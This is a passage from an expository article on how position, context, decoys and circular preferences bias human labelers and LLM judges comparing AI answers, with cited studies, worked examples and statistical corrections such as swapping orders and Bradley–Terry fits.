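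The layout of the prompt can reverse the direction of the bias. Zarei and colleagues placed the article either before or after the two summaries. In seven of eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favoured the summary next to the article. When the article came first, DeepSeek-V3.1 chose whichever summary was shown first in both orders on 52% of pairs, and whichever was shown second on 1%. When the article came last, the figures were 7% and 26%. A developer who measures $b$ with one prompt can't assume it will have the same value, or even the same sign, with another.

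Comparable figures for people who judge AI answers are hard to find. The experiments with music, colours and survey questions show that people can favour an option because of its position, but they don't measure how often this changes a labeler's choice between two chatbot answers.

### Allowing the judge to call a tie

When Zarei and colleagues let judges call two summaries equal, swapping the order changed the judges' verdicts more often in six of eight settings. An "equal" option should help if position matters only when a judge can't tell the summaries apart, and the judges did choose the same position in both orders less often in seven of the settings. But they often called a tie in one order and picked a winner in the other.

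With the article first, GPT-5-mini originally chose the summary in the same position in both orders on 27% of pairs. Allowing ties reduced this to 13%, but on another 26% of pairs it called a tie in only one order, so its two verdicts disagreed on 39% of pairs. DeepSeek-V3.1 called a tie on just one of 1,200 pairs, yet its flip rate with the article first rose from 53% to 70%, so merely mentioning ties had changed its choices between the summaries.

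The "equal" option worked better when the judges had to examine the summaries first. They wrote an analysis for each of four criteria, such as informativeness and fluency, and then gave a verdict on each. Total disagreement was 44% to 65% lower than in criterion-by-criterion judging without the analysis or the "equal" option.

That baseline is weak, because the judges were often less consistent when judging by criterion than when giving a single overall verdict. When the article came last, the improved method reduced GPT-4o-mini's disagreement from 82% to 36%, but the rate for overall verdicts was 46%. When the article came first, the improved method produced more disagreement than overall verdicts did, 36% against 28%. The other three judges improved relative to both baselines.

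The judges also gained consistency largely by calling ties. They called a tie in both orders on 51% to 67% of the criterion-level comparisons, and picked the same winner in both orders on only 9% to 29%. Ties are the right result if the summaries were equally good, but Zarei and colleagues had no human judgments to check this against. A developer who needs a winner for each pair would get few usable verdicts.

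### Correcting for order, and what it costs

The easiest correction is to randomise the order of the answers, which requires no extra comparisons. It also suits human labelers, who might remember a pair if they saw it again in reverse. But randomising removes the bias only on average. Verdicts that depended on position stay in the data and shrink the estimated gaps between answers.

With an LLM judge, a developer can ask for each comparison in both orders, at twice the cost. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual rule, which Bansal and colleagues also used for GPT-3.5: if the winner changes, record a tie. In the worked example, with a gap of 0.4 and a $b$ of 0.8, two independent verdicts would produce these results:

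| Verdicts in the two orders | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Better answer wins both | 31% |
| Worse answer wins both | 14% |
| First position wins both | 46% |
| Second position wins both | 9% |

The last two rows, which make up 55% of pairs, become ties. If each tie counts as half a win for both answers, the better answer scores 58.5%, the same as with balanced orders. The rule therefore helps identify which individual verdicts to distrust, but it doesn't improve the estimated gap.

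Verdicts that flip when the answers are swapped contain little information about which answer is correct. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) tested four judges on JudgeBench. Their verdicts from one order matched the reference answer on 60–69% of the pairs that did not flip, but on only 47–51% of those that did. Over both orders, accuracy on flipped pairs must be 50%, because exactly one of two opposite verdicts is right. Neither order was clearly better in the test, so a developer can't solve the problem by always using the first verdict. Recording flipped pairs as ties is also harmless if flips occur mainly on close pairs, though the evidence on that is mixed.

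The same study predicted flips from the judge's internal activations while it read the pair in one order. This might make the second comparison unnecessary for many pairs, but it requires access to the model's activations.

Some developers may prefer to drop the flipped pairs. In the example, the better answer wins 69% of the pairs that remain, which implies a gap of 0.8. This is exactly twice the true gap, because the order effect cancels when the odds from the two orders are multiplied:

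$$e^{0.4+0.8} \times e^{0.4-0.8} = e^{2 \times 0.4}$$

Halving the fitted gap therefore recovers the true gap, but this approach discards more than half the pairs. The calculation assumes that errors in the two orders are independent, which is doubtful if a judge misreads the same answer in both orders.

For judges that return probabilities, a developer can average the results from both orders instead of recording ties. Lukassen and colleagues found that this changed the accuracy of typed decision models by between −0.2 and +3.8 percentage points. The *Hitchhiker's Guide* recommends telling a judge to ignore the order, which takes less computation, but the typed decision models favoured a position even though Lukassen and colleagues included this instruction in their prompts.

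A statistical model can also estimate $b$ and remove it. *DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) fits Davidson and Beaver's formula with a separate $b$ for each judge, then ranks the options by their remaining scores. Arena corrects for length in a similar way.

The method can estimate $b$, the advantage of being shown first, without showing every pair in both orders. Suppose a judge compares A with B, B with C, and C with A, and the first-named option always comes first. Each comparison has log-odds equal to the quality gap between the two options plus $b$. The three gaps add up to zero, so the three log-odds add up to $3b$. But if a developer only compares new models with old ones and always puts the new model first, no amount of data can separate the new model's quality from the advantage of being shown first.

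Cai and colleagues object to averaging win rates across the two orders because the averages generally don't fit a Bradley–Terry model. Suppose three answers are spaced 2 points apart and $b$ is also 2. The averaged win rates between neighbouring answers imply a gap of 1.05, which should put the best answer 2.10 above the worst, but the averaged win rate between those two implies 2.74. The mismatch is small if $b$ is small, so averaging may be good enough for a judge that hardly reacts to order.

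To test DIAL, Cai and colleagues collected more than 410,000 judgments from 21 LLM judges, with answers shown in both orders. For five order-sensitive judges, they then kept 95% of the comparisons in one order and 5% in the other. A fit that ignored order became much worse at predicting human preferences, while DIAL remained stable.

Estimating $b$ requires enough comparisons to connect all the options, and the correction applies to average scores, not individual verdicts. DIAL's formula doesn't allow for ties. It also assumes that $b$ is constant for each judge, but Zarei and colleagues found that moving the article can reverse a judge's bias. An LLM judge may still disagree with people after the order effect is removed, so DIAL uses a limited number of human comparisons to adjust the final ranking. A developer who only wants to remove the order effect doesn't need those human comparisons.

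### Order effects in ratings

Scoring answers one at a time removes the choice between first and second position, but a judge with a written scale still has to pick a score from a list. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, gave six open models a five-point scale with a description of each score. They rearranged the list so that every score appeared equally often in every position, which means an unbiased judge would choose each position 20% of the time.

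When scoring news summaries, Gemma-3-27B chose the option listed last 31% of the time and the one listed first 12% of the time. GPT-OSS-20B favoured the first option, choosing it 28% of the time, while the larger GPT-OSS-120B showed almost no position bias. Changing the number of points on the scale didn't remove the bias, which was usually weakest with three or five points.

Bias from the order of a rubric is less direct than position bias in comparisons, because a fixed rubric order applies to every answer, while putting one answer first in a comparison helps it at the other's expense. A judge that favours the last position in the rubric may score every answer too high and still rank them correctly.

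Xu and colleagues scored four answers to each prompt ten times each with the usual list and with rearranged lists. The top answer changed on 15–41% of prompts, depending on the judge and the data set. Position bias may not explain all of these changes. With the usual list and no randomness, a judge gives nearly the same whole number every time, so several answers can easily tie for first place. Averaging across different lists produces finer scores that break those ties. This could be why the top answer also changed on 21–38% of prompts for GPT-OSS-120B, the least biased judge.

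When a judge scores several criteria in one prompt, the order of the criteria also affects the scores. Moving a criterion up or down the list changed its average score by up to 0.8 points on a five-point scale. A developer could avoid this by asking about each criterion separately, though this would require more calls to the judge.

Averaging over a few shuffled orders of the scores gives most of the benefit of averaging over many. In Xu and colleagues' tests, three orders gave about 70% of the improvement in agreement with human ratings that ten orders gave, and five gave 87%. Telling the judge to ignore the order had almost no effect. Giving it worked examples for both ends of the scale reduced the bias by about a third without extra calls to the judge.

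When people rate items in a series, one score can affect the next. Damisch, Mussweiler and Plessner (2006) found that gymnasts at the 2004 Olympics tended to score higher if the previous gymnast had scored well. In an experiment, when judges saw the two gymnasts as different, their scores moved away from the previous score instead. An excellent answer might therefore make a labeler too generous with the next one, or too harsh if the two answers seem different.

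Carry-over can affect comparisons too. Hellström's reference level depends partly on what a person has recently experienced, so earlier pairs can affect how a labeler weighs the next one. Randomizing the item order for each labeler prevents the same answer from always benefiting, but the extra variation in the scores remains. An LLM judge that scores each answer in a separate conversation avoids carry-over because it doesn't see the previous answers.

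## How the other options on show change a judgment

People tend to judge an average answer more favorably when they see it beside a poor one than when they see it beside a good one. Psychologists call this a contrast effect. If someone asks how long to boil an egg for a firm yolk, "about ten minutes" is an adequate reply. It looks expert next to a reply that recommends four minutes, but incomplete next to one that also explains how to cool the egg. Swapping the order of the answers doesn't cancel this effect, because the judge still compares the same two answers.

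### Contrast within a pair and across pairs

In a single pair, simple contrast exaggerates the gap without changing the winner. Suppose B is 1 point better than A, and a judge who sees them together shifts each score away from the other by a quarter of the gap. The gap grows to 1.5 points, and under the Bradley–Terry formula B's chance of winning rises from 73% to 82%.

Contrast can distort a ranking when it exaggerates some differences between answers more than others, for instance differences in length more than differences in accuracy. An answer's results then depend on which answers it was compared with, and no single score can reproduce them. If contrast exaggerated every difference by the same factor, the fitted scores would spread out, as they would if the judge became more consistent, but the ranking would stay the same.

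Contrast matters more when the judge can see the other answers while scoring each one. "About ten minutes" might get a 6 beside the four-minute reply and a 4 beside the fuller one. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) used PRISM, a data set in which people score several answers at each turn of a conversation. They were cautious with these scores, comparing them only within the same turn. They then turned every difference in score, however small, into a preference for one answer over another.

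*The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026), a study of systems in which AI agents see one another's work, found that some LLM judges rated the same answer more generously when they also saw that work, while others rated it more harshly. No judge's shift changed direction when the researchers excluded ratings of answers from the judge's own model family, so a bias towards related models doesn't explain the direction. Part of the shift may be legitimate, though, because another agent's work can help a judge notice an error.

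### A fixed opponent on a leaderboard

The number of pairs to compare grows quickly as models are added, so benchmarks such as Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval compare each model with a single reference model and rank the models by how often they beat it.

*Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the choice of reference matters. Five LLM judges compared all 231 pairs of 22 models on 750 prompts. The researchers then used each model in turn as the only reference and compared the resulting ranking with the one from all pairs. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the best reference, Gemma 3 27B, put about 5 of the 231 pairs in a different order from the all-pairs ranking, while the worst, OpenAI's o3, did so for about 21. Compared with Arena's ranking from human votes, the rankings had between 21% and 34% of pairs in the opposite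 order, and o3 was again the worst reference.

o3 was also the strongest of the 22 models, and the weakest models made poor references too. A reference that nearly always wins or nearly always loses says little about how the others compare. o3 beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts, so those prompts hardly helped to rank the rest.

Comparing two models against a much stronger reference model makes them harder to tell apart, even if judges show no contrast effects. Suppose the two models are half a point apart on the Bradley–Terry scale. Against a reference equal to the weaker model, that model wins 50% of the time and the stronger one wins 62%. Against a reference 3 points above the weaker model, they win 5% and 8% of the time, and telling them apart takes roughly four times as many prompts.

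Even with a well-chosen reference, many comparisons are uninformative. Don-Yehiya and colleagues count a prompt as informative about two models if their results against the reference differ. On average, 45% of prompts were informative with o3 as the reference and 61% with o3 Mini, the highest figure. A developer needs 617 informative prompts to detect that one model does better than another on 55% of them. That requires about 1,370 prompts in total with o3 as the reference and 1,010 with o3 Mini, but the benchmark has only 750. The researchers recommend using a mediocre model as the reference for leaderboards, and advise against using a reference when comparing three or fewer models.

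The choice of reference matters even more if the judge prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, because each model then looks best against a different opponent. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found rankings highly sensitive to the reference for this reason. Comparing all pairs and fitting Bradley–Terry scores gave steadier rankings that agreed better with Arena's.

### A third option in the list

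Listwise ranking puts several rivals on view at once. The Plackett–Luce model, the usual way to turn rankings into scores, assumes that the extra rivals don't affect how any two answers compare. This assumption is called the independence of irrelevant alternatives. In symbols,

$$\frac{P(B \text{ comes first})}{P(A \text{ comes first})} = \frac{e^{r_B}}{e^{r_A}}$$

and no other answer's score appears on the right. If B is 1 point better than A, it comes first 2.7 times as often as A, whether the list has two answers or ten.

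Adding a near-duplicate is enough to break the rule. A copy of B with one word changed will take first places mainly from B and leave A's share almost intact. Choice researchers had long accepted this, but most of their models still assumed regularity, a weaker condition under which adding an option can never make an existing one more popular. Huber, Payne and Puto (1982) showed in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives* that regularity fails too.

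In one example, a buyer chooses between a six-pack of beer that costs $1.80, with a quality rating of 50, and one that costs $2.60, with a rating of 70. The choice depends on how much the buyer cares about quality. A third six-pack, the decoy, costs $1.80 and has a rating of 40. Nobody should want it, because the other $1.80 beer is better at the same price. The $2.60 beer is also better than the decoy, but it costs more. Adding a decoy like this makes people more likely to choose the option that clearly beats it, in this case the $1.80 beer rated 50. This is called the attraction effect.

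Huber and colleagues asked 153 business students to choose among beers, cars, restaurants and three other kinds of product. Some choices included a decoy, which was worse than one of the other options. Hardly anyone picked the decoys, but adding one raised that other option's share of choices by an average of 9 percentage points. One car's share rose from 44% to 66%. The shift was only 3 points among 93 students who repeated the choices two weeks later without the decoys, perhaps because they remembered their earlier answers.

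One explanation the researchers considered is that a decoy with a quality of 40 widens the range of quality shown from 20 points to 30, which may make the expensive beer's 20-point advantage look smaller. But decoys that widened the range further, such as a beer with a quality of 30, worked no better, so this can't fully explain the effect. People may also compare the options two at a time and count wins, and the decoy gives the cheap beer an easy win that the expensive one doesn't get.

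The compromise effect benefits whichever option is in the middle. Suppose the third beer costs $3.40 and has a quality of 90. The $2.60 beer, previously the expensive choice, becomes the moderate one, so more people should choose it over the $1.80 beer. *Extremeness Aversion and Attribute Balance Effects in Choice* (2004) gives the usual explanation, that the middle option has only small disadvantages compared with either neighbour, while each extreme has a large disadvantage compared with the other. Adding a very long answer to a list could similarly make a fairly long one look moderate.

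### How well these effects replicate

The attraction effect is reliable when people choose from tables of numbers. In *A registered report on presentation factors that influence the attraction effect*, Hasan, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested 2,293 people online with products such as laptops and highlighters. The decoy was meant to help each option equally often, so without an attraction effect people would have chosen the helped and unhelped options equally often. They chose the helped option about 1.5 times as often as the unhelped one. The effect was statistically significant in 23 of 24 display conditions, and weaker when the unhelped option was displayed between the decoy and the helped option.

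The effect also varied with the products. For two products taken from an earlier study that had found very strong effects, the result was significant in 20 of the 24 conditions. For three products with new figures, it was significant in only 11, although there was more data for those products.

The attraction effect often disappears when options are not described with numbers. Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014), in *The Limits of Attraction*, ran 19 studies with options that people could taste, see or recognise by name, and found no attraction effect in any of them. They also tested a choice of televisions, where a decoy raised the target's share from 33% to 57% when a number described the picture quality, but lowered it from 53% to 35% when a photo showed the quality instead. A repeat with about 4,000 web users again found an attraction effect with numbers and none with photos, though the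 decoy did not lower the target's share this time. Brendl, Atasoy and Samson (2022), in *Preferential Attraction Effects With Visual Stimuli*, likewise describe the effect as robust only for numerical options.

AI answers are texts, so labelers who only read them may show little of the effect. The rating form could restore it. In another of Frederick and colleagues' television studies, people saw photos but had to rate the picture quality before choosing, and the decoy then raised the target's share from 34% to 41%. A labeler who has to score accuracy and clarity before ranking the answers creates a similar table of numbers. This is only a possibility, since rating before choosing had no effect in their study of gambles.

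*A meta-analysis of extremeness aversion* (2016) combined 142 experimental observations and found that people choose middle options more often, but that the size of the effect depends heavily on the method. *Where are the context effects?*, a meta-analysis of 23 papers, distinguishes two ways of measuring such effects. Adding a third option reliably changed how the original two compared with each other. Attraction and compromise effects raised an option's share of all choices only weakly, partly because any new option can also take some choices for itself. The first measure matters more for training data from rankings, because developers split each ranking into pairs.

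Language models can show both effects. *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (2024) found an attraction effect when GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 chose between job candidates, and a compromise effect mainly in GPT-4. When qualifications were given as numbers, the results fitted the idea that a decoy works best when the target is better than it in every respect. Both models are old, and people show the attraction effect most easily when options are described by numbers, as these candidates were.

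Tripathi and colleagues ran a more general test on AI answers. They had two Llama 3 models rank three answers to a prompt, then replaced one of the three and checked whether the order of the other two reversed. These were the results:

| Judge | Replaced answer shown last | Replaced answer shown first |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 10.5% | 17.0% |
| Llama 3, 70 billion | 7.1% | 13.5% |

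The two answers being compared were shown in the same order relative to each other, so a change in their order can't explain the reversals. But Tripathi and colleagues don't report how often the ranking would reverse if the judge ranked the same three answers twice, so part of the 7–17% reversal rate may be ordinary inconsistency. Reversals were more common when the replaced answer came first, which suggests that the first answer affects how the model judges the ones after it. The models may also be less consistent about answers in second and third place.

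### Long lists and shorter tasks

In *Judged in Company*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) studied judges that grade many unrelated items in one prompt, which developers do to save money. An item's verdict could flip when its place in the list, the order of its neighbours or the set of items in the prompt changed. The judge's earlier verdicts and the neighbours' texts both contributed to these flips.

Small shifts in score can flip many pass-or-fail verdicts. Xie and Alanwar show that the share of verdicts that flip grows with the square root of the variance that the context adds to the scores. Suppose the scores follow a normal curve and the pass mark is in the middle. Two different contexts then give opposite verdicts on 4.5% of items if the context accounts for 1% of the variance, and on 9% if it accounts for 4%.

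Repetition also has a limited benefit, because flips fall with the square root of the variance. Removing three-quarters of the variance still leaves half the flips. When Xie and Alanwar shuffled each batch nine times and took a majority vote, 52–60% of the flips remained. Shuffling can't remove the effect of which items are in the batch. Xie and Alanwar recommend grading ambiguous items one at a time and storing the shared part of the prompt so that the model doesn't process it again for each item.

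For people, ranking a long list is also slow. Best–worst scaling, which the marketing researcher Jordan Louviere developed in the late 1980s, shortens the task. The judge sees perhaps four answers and marks only the best and the worst. These two marks settle five of the six possible pairs, leaving only the order of the middle two unknown. A simple score for each answer is

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{times best} - \text{times worst}}{\text{times shown}}$$

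An answer that is judged best in four of ten sets and worst in one scores (4 − 1) / 10 = 0.3. Because the judge picks only the best and worst in each set, they don't have to order near-equal answers in the middle, where their choices would be least reliable. But an average answer can be the best of a weak set, so the sets have to vary enough that each answer is compared with a wide range of others.

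### Ratings are relative too

A defender of comparisons can reply that ratings are relative too, since even the buyers in Hsee's study who saw only one serving of ice cream compared it with its cup. On this view, a labeler who rates an answer 5 out of 7 is comparing it with remembered answers that the developer can't see.

The psychologist Allen Parducci developed this idea into range-frequency theory in the 1960s. According to the theory, a rating depends partly on where an item falls between the worst and best in its context, and partly on how many of the other items it beats. Let $s_i$ be the item's quality, $N$ the number of items in the context, and $\text{rank}_i$ the item's position counting up from the worst. The judgment $J_i$, on a scale from 0 to 1, is

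$$J_i = w\,\frac{s_i - s_{\min}}{s_{\max} - s_{\min}} + (1-w)\,\frac{\text{rank}_i - 1}{N-1}$$

where $w$ is the weight on the range. Suppose $w$ is 0.5 and a labeler rates an answer with a quality of 6. If the five answers in mind have qualities of 2, 3, 4, 6 and 10, this one is halfway up the range and beats three of the other four. $J$ is 0.625, or 4.75 on a scale from 1 to 7. If the qualities are 2, 6, 8, 9 and 10, the answer is still halfway up the range but beats only one of the others, and its rating falls to 3.25.

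The same answer can therefore lose 1.5 points because the rater has seen better ones. The theory also explains why the students in Hsee and colleagues' study rated the same exam score differently depending on what they knew about other scores. As long as the remembered set stays the same, though, a rater should still rate a better answer above a worse one, because $J$ always rises with quality.

When answers differ on more than one attribute, the range a labeler remembers from earlier answers can change which one gets the higher rating. Suppose answer A leads B by 1 point on accuracy, and B leads A by 3 points on polish. The labeler cares equally about both attributes and judges each difference against the range seen so far. If earlier answers spanned 2 points of accuracy and 8 of polish, A's lead covers half the accuracy range and B's covers three-eighths of the polish range, so A gets the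 higher rating. If they spanned 5 points of accuracy and still 8 of polish, A's lead covers only a fifth of its range, so B gets the higher rating. Huber and colleagues suggested the same mechanism for their decoys, but there the option that widened the range was shown with the others.

In an absolute identification task, people learn numbers for a set of stimuli, such as ten tones of increasing loudness, and then try to give the right number for each tone when they hear it alone. They do surprisingly badly, even when they can easily tell the same tones apart in pairs. *Absolute Identification by Relative Judgment* (Stewart, Brown and Chater, 2005) proposes that people judge each tone's difference from the previous one and add it to the previous tone's correct number, without using any lasting memory of absolute loudness. For example, someone who has just learned that the last tone was number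 4, and hears one that seems two steps louder, would say 6.

This theory is disputed. Brown, Marley and Lacouture found that people were more accurate after a large jump between stimuli, and argued that the model could not predict this without failing elsewhere. In *Absolute Identification Is Relative*, Stewart replied that the model does predict the effect when fitted to individual trials, though it underestimates its size. *Relative judgement is relatively difficult* reports more experimental evidence against the theory. The theory also applies imperfectly to labelers, because nobody tells them the correct score for the answer they have just rated. But the weaker claim, that recent items affect supposedly absolute judgments, has good support. In *Sequence Effects in Categorization of Simple Perceptual Stimuli*, Stewart, Brown and Chater found strong effects of recent items when people sorted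 simple stimuli into categories.

Even if ratings are relative, hiding the rival answer makes a practical difference. A decoy on the screen can help one answer and not another, and an opponent on the screen affects only the answer it is paired with. The range of answers a labeler remembers applies to every answer they rate in the same period, so its effect largely cancels when a developer compares those answers. It doesn't cancel between labelers who have seen different material, or over months of data collection if the model keeps improving. As the model improves, labelers come to expect more, and an answer that once earned a 6 may earn only a 5.

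A developer can choose which other answers, if any, an LLM judge sees before it rates one. In *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026), the judge first scores an example answer to another question of the same type, then sees that example and its score while rating each of four candidate answers. The example may create its own contrast effect, but that effect is the same for all four candidates. Because each question gets a new example, scores for answers to different questions can still shift relative to one another.

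## Preferences that run in a circle

A judge who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A has no favourite. No set of scores can match all three choices, because A's score would have to be above B's, B's above C's and C's above A's. Psychologists call such preferences intransitive. They can come from one judge who applies a sensible rule or from combining the choices of several judges who disagree, and ordinary inconsistency can be mistaken for either.

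### A consistent rule that makes a circle

Suppose a judge cares most about accuracy but ignores small differences in it. If two answers differ by more than 1 point for accuracy, the judge picks the more accurate one. Otherwise, the judge picks the one with the better style. The judge compares these answers two at a time:

| Answer | Accuracy | Style |
|---|---|---|
| X | 7 | 9 |
| Y | 8 | 7 |
| Z | 9 | 5 |

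X and Y differ by only 1 point in accuracy, so the judge decides on style and prefers X. The judge prefers Y to Z for the same reason. But Z is 2 points more accurate than X, so the judge prefers Z to X. The judge made no reading errors and would give the same verdicts if asked again.

A developer who started with Z and kept whichever answer won would switch to Y and then to X, which loses to Z. Each switch lowers accuracy by one point, too little to count under the rule, but together they lower it by two points, which is enough to decide the comparison.

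A judge who adds up scores using fixed weights can't produce this circle. Y scores 1 point higher than X on accuracy and 2 points lower on style, and Z differs from Y by the same amounts. Y's total therefore falls between those of X and Z, or all three totals are equal.

The psychologist Amos Tversky studied this rule in 1969 and called it a "lexicographic semiorder". He also described a judge who counts every difference but doesn't weigh each one in proportion to its size. Suppose a judge squares the difference in accuracy and multiplies the difference in style by 0.75. X then beats Y by 1.5 to 1, and Y beats Z by the same margin, but Z beats X by 4 to 3. Side-by-side comparison could produce this kind of circle if a large gap in accuracy stands out more than two small ones combined.

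### Tversky's lotteries

Tversky tested the idea on choices between five lotteries, which ran from a 7-in-24 chance of winning $5 to an 11-in-24 chance of winning $4. Each step raised the chance of winning by 1 in 24 and cut the prize by 25 cents. He expected some people to choose the larger prize when the odds were close and the better odds when they were far apart.

*Violations of transitive preference* (Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues, 2024) describes Tversky's procedure. Eighteen students first chose between neighbouring lotteries and between the two extremes. Tversky invited back only the eight who showed the expected pattern. Over five weekly sessions, they chose 20 times from each of the ten possible pairs, with unrelated choices in between. At the end of each session, they played one of their chosen lotteries for real money.

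People often change their minds about the same pair, so Tversky counted a lottery as preferred if a participant chose it more than half the time. By this standard, six of the eight participants had circular preferences, and the circularity was statistically significant for five. Because he had selected the eight for showing the pattern, these figures don't measure how common circular preferences are. He never tested the other ten students for them.

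### Changing one's mind can look like a circle

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, argue that preferences can appear circular under Tversky's standard when they are not. They imagine an academic adviser who meets a student three times a week and always chooses the nearer of two proposed places. She teaches beside the alumni center (A) on Mondays, the library (B) on Wednesdays and the coffee shop (C) on Fridays. From nearest to farthest, she ranks the places ABC on Mondays, BCA on Wednesdays and CAB on Fridays.

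Suppose a person has a clear first, second and third choice among A, B and C every day, but the order changes from day to day. Over many weeks, she could choose A over B two-thirds of the time, B over C two-thirds of the time, and C over A two-thirds of the time. Her majority choices would then form a circle, although each day's ranking was consistent.

The alternative that Regenwetter and colleagues propose, a mixture model, assumes that a person has some complete ranking at each moment, but not always the same one. This limits what the choices can look like. For any three options,

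$$P(A \text{ over } B) + P(B \text{ over } C) - P(A \text{ over } C) \le 1$$

With five or fewer options and no ties allowed, the choices fit the mixture model if and only if every set of three options satisfies this inequality. The adviser's choices just satisfy it, because 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1.

Another adviser in their example chooses A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time, and A over C 70% of the time. His majority choices form a consistent order, but the sum is 1.1. Someone who prefers A to B on 90% of occasions and B to C on 90% must hold both preferences on at least 80% of occasions, so if he always had a ranking, he would choose A over C at least 80% of the time. The majority test therefore misses this adviser's inconsistency and wrongly flags the other adviser.

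Regenwetter and colleagues applied the inequality to 107 sets of choices from earlier studies of groups. Many of those studies were designed to produce circles. Only 12 sets violated the inequality, and four of those violations were statistically significant. With a 5% threshold, chance could produce about that many. They also point out that Iverson and Falmagne corrected an error in Tversky's statistics in 1985, which left only one of his participants with a significant violation. Few of the hundreds of later papers that cite Tversky mention the correction.

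The mixture model fit Tversky's own data poorly for at most two of the eight participants. Most of the apparent circles are therefore compatible with preferences that vary but never run in a circle. *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences* applied the same test to patients with damage to the front of the brain and reports that their preferences also varied without running in a circle.

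Passing the test doesn't prove that someone always has a ranking, though. A person could prefer A to B, B to C and C to A half the time, and the reverse the other half. This person never has a ranking, but chooses each option in each pair 50% of the time. The sum is 0.5, so the choices pass easily.

Later statistical analyses have also been less favourable to the mixture model. According to Ranyard and colleagues, a 2014 analysis by Cavagnaro and Davis-Stober (a co-author of the 2011 paper) found strong evidence against it for three of Tversky's eight participants, and similar analyses of four replications did so for about a quarter of participants. When Ranyard and colleagues compared explanations for Tversky's data, weighing every difference best explained the choices of five people with circular majorities, while ignoring small differences, the rule Tversky had emphasised, best explained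 the choices of only one.

Researchers still disagree about how well the result replicates. *Risky decision making* reports that recent studies did not reproduce Tversky's pattern, while Ranyard and colleagues count several successful replications. The two groups can disagree even about the same choices. In one replication, a model without circular majorities fitted every participant, but a model with them also fitted four. Some people probably do have circular preferences between options designed to provoke them. It is much less clear how often this happens with ordinary options, including AI answers.

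### Consistent raters, circular majority

The adviser's three days could just as well be three people. Suppose three raters score answers A, B and C from 1 to 3:

| Rater | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Second | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Third | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Average | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Suppose two of three raters prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. If a developer asks all three about each pair and records the majority preference, the data set will contain a circle even if each rater's own preferences are consistent. The Marquis de Condorcet described this voting paradox in 1785.

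Such a circle arises only when raters disagree in a particular way. If three raters each hold one of the six possible rankings of three options at random, the majority preferences form a circle in 12 of the 216 combinations, or 5.6%. Raters who largely agree will produce fewer circles.

The average ratings can't form a circle, because each answer has only one average. But here they hide the conflict between the raters. Each rater in the table has a clear favourite and a clear least favourite, yet the averages would be the same if all three raters had given every answer a 2 and been happy with any of them. A developer needs the individual ratings to tell the two cases apart.

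Averaging can also produce a winner only because one rater uses a wider part of the scale. If the first rater gives A a 5 instead of a 3, A's average rises to 2.7 and A wins, even though no rater's ranking has changed. The higher score may mean that this rater cares more about the choice, or only that they like to use high numbers.

The same arithmetic can make a single judge's preferences run in a circle. If the three rows of the table represent accuracy, clarity and brevity, and the judge picks whichever answer is better on more of these criteria, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two criteria to one. Adding up the scores instead would give a three-way tie.

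### How many circles would chance produce?

A noisy judge will produce some circles even if every answer has a fixed hidden score. Comparing three answers in pairs, without ties, has eight possible outcomes. Two of these are circles, so a judge who guesses at random produces a circle 25% of the time.

A judge who does much better than guessing still produces quite a few. Suppose A, B and C are each 1 point apart on the Bradley–Terry scale. The better answer wins 73% of the time between neighbours and 88% of the time between the extremes. The chance of a circle, in either direction, is

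$$0.73 \times 0.73 \times 0.12 + 0.27 \times 0.27 \times 0.88 \approx 0.13$$

Without a baseline from repeated verdicts, a 13% rate of circles is therefore no evidence against Bradley–Terry.

This makes it hard to interpret a measurement in the appendix to Tripathi and colleagues' study. They had two Llama 3 models compare answers from a public data set, and measured how often a model preferred A to B and B to C, but not A to C. The rate was 10.8% for the 8-billion-parameter model and 7.6% for the 70-billion-parameter one. When the models judged only how well answers followed instructions, the rates were 8.5% and 6.0%. Tripathi and colleagues varied the order of the answers to limit position bias, but they don't report how often a model gave the same verdict when a comparison was repeated. Their definition also counts cases where A and C tied, so not every case is a circle.

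### Most of the circles are ties

Ties can break transitivity. Suppose three answers have hidden qualities of 5.0, 5.4 and 5.8, and the judge calls any difference below 0.5 a tie. The middle answer ties with both of the others, but the best answer beats the worst. Strictly, this is a violation, because two answers that tie with a third should also tie with each other. It does little harm, because the judge still ranks the best answer first.

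If three items are compared in pairs and each comparison can end in a win, a loss or a tie, there are 27 combinations of results. Thirteen fit a ranking that allows ties and 14 do not. Only two of those 14 are true circles, in which every comparison has a winner. The other 12 include at least one tie.

In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, two older OpenAI models judged pairs of answers to 805 instructions. For each pair, the researchers ran the judge twice in each order and averaged its probability of preferring a given answer. They counted an average between 47.5% and 52.5% as a tie, then repeated the analysis without this rule. The table gives the share of instructions with a violation of transitivity for four sets of three models. The gaps are the differences in strength between the first and second models and between the second and third.

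| Gaps between the three models | GPT-4-Turbo, with ties | GPT-4-Turbo, no ties | GPT-3.5-Turbo, with ties | GPT-3.5-Turbo, no ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large, large | 4.0% | 0.3% | 21.4% | 1.1% |
| Large, small | 6.0% | 1.2% | 22.5% | 0.3% |
| Small, large | 4.0% | 1.0% | 22.9% | 1.9% |
| Small, small | 8.5% | 2.9% | 20.9% | 2.0% |

Without ties, the rate stays below 3% for both judges. GPT-4-Turbo produced the most violations when all three models were close in quality, which we would expect if many violations come from uncertainty.

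Nearly all of GPT-4-Turbo's violations also involved position bias. For the three closest models, the judge favoured the same answers in either order on 217 instructions, and only one of these instructions produced a violation. The other 67 violations came from the 588 instructions on which at least one verdict depended on the order.

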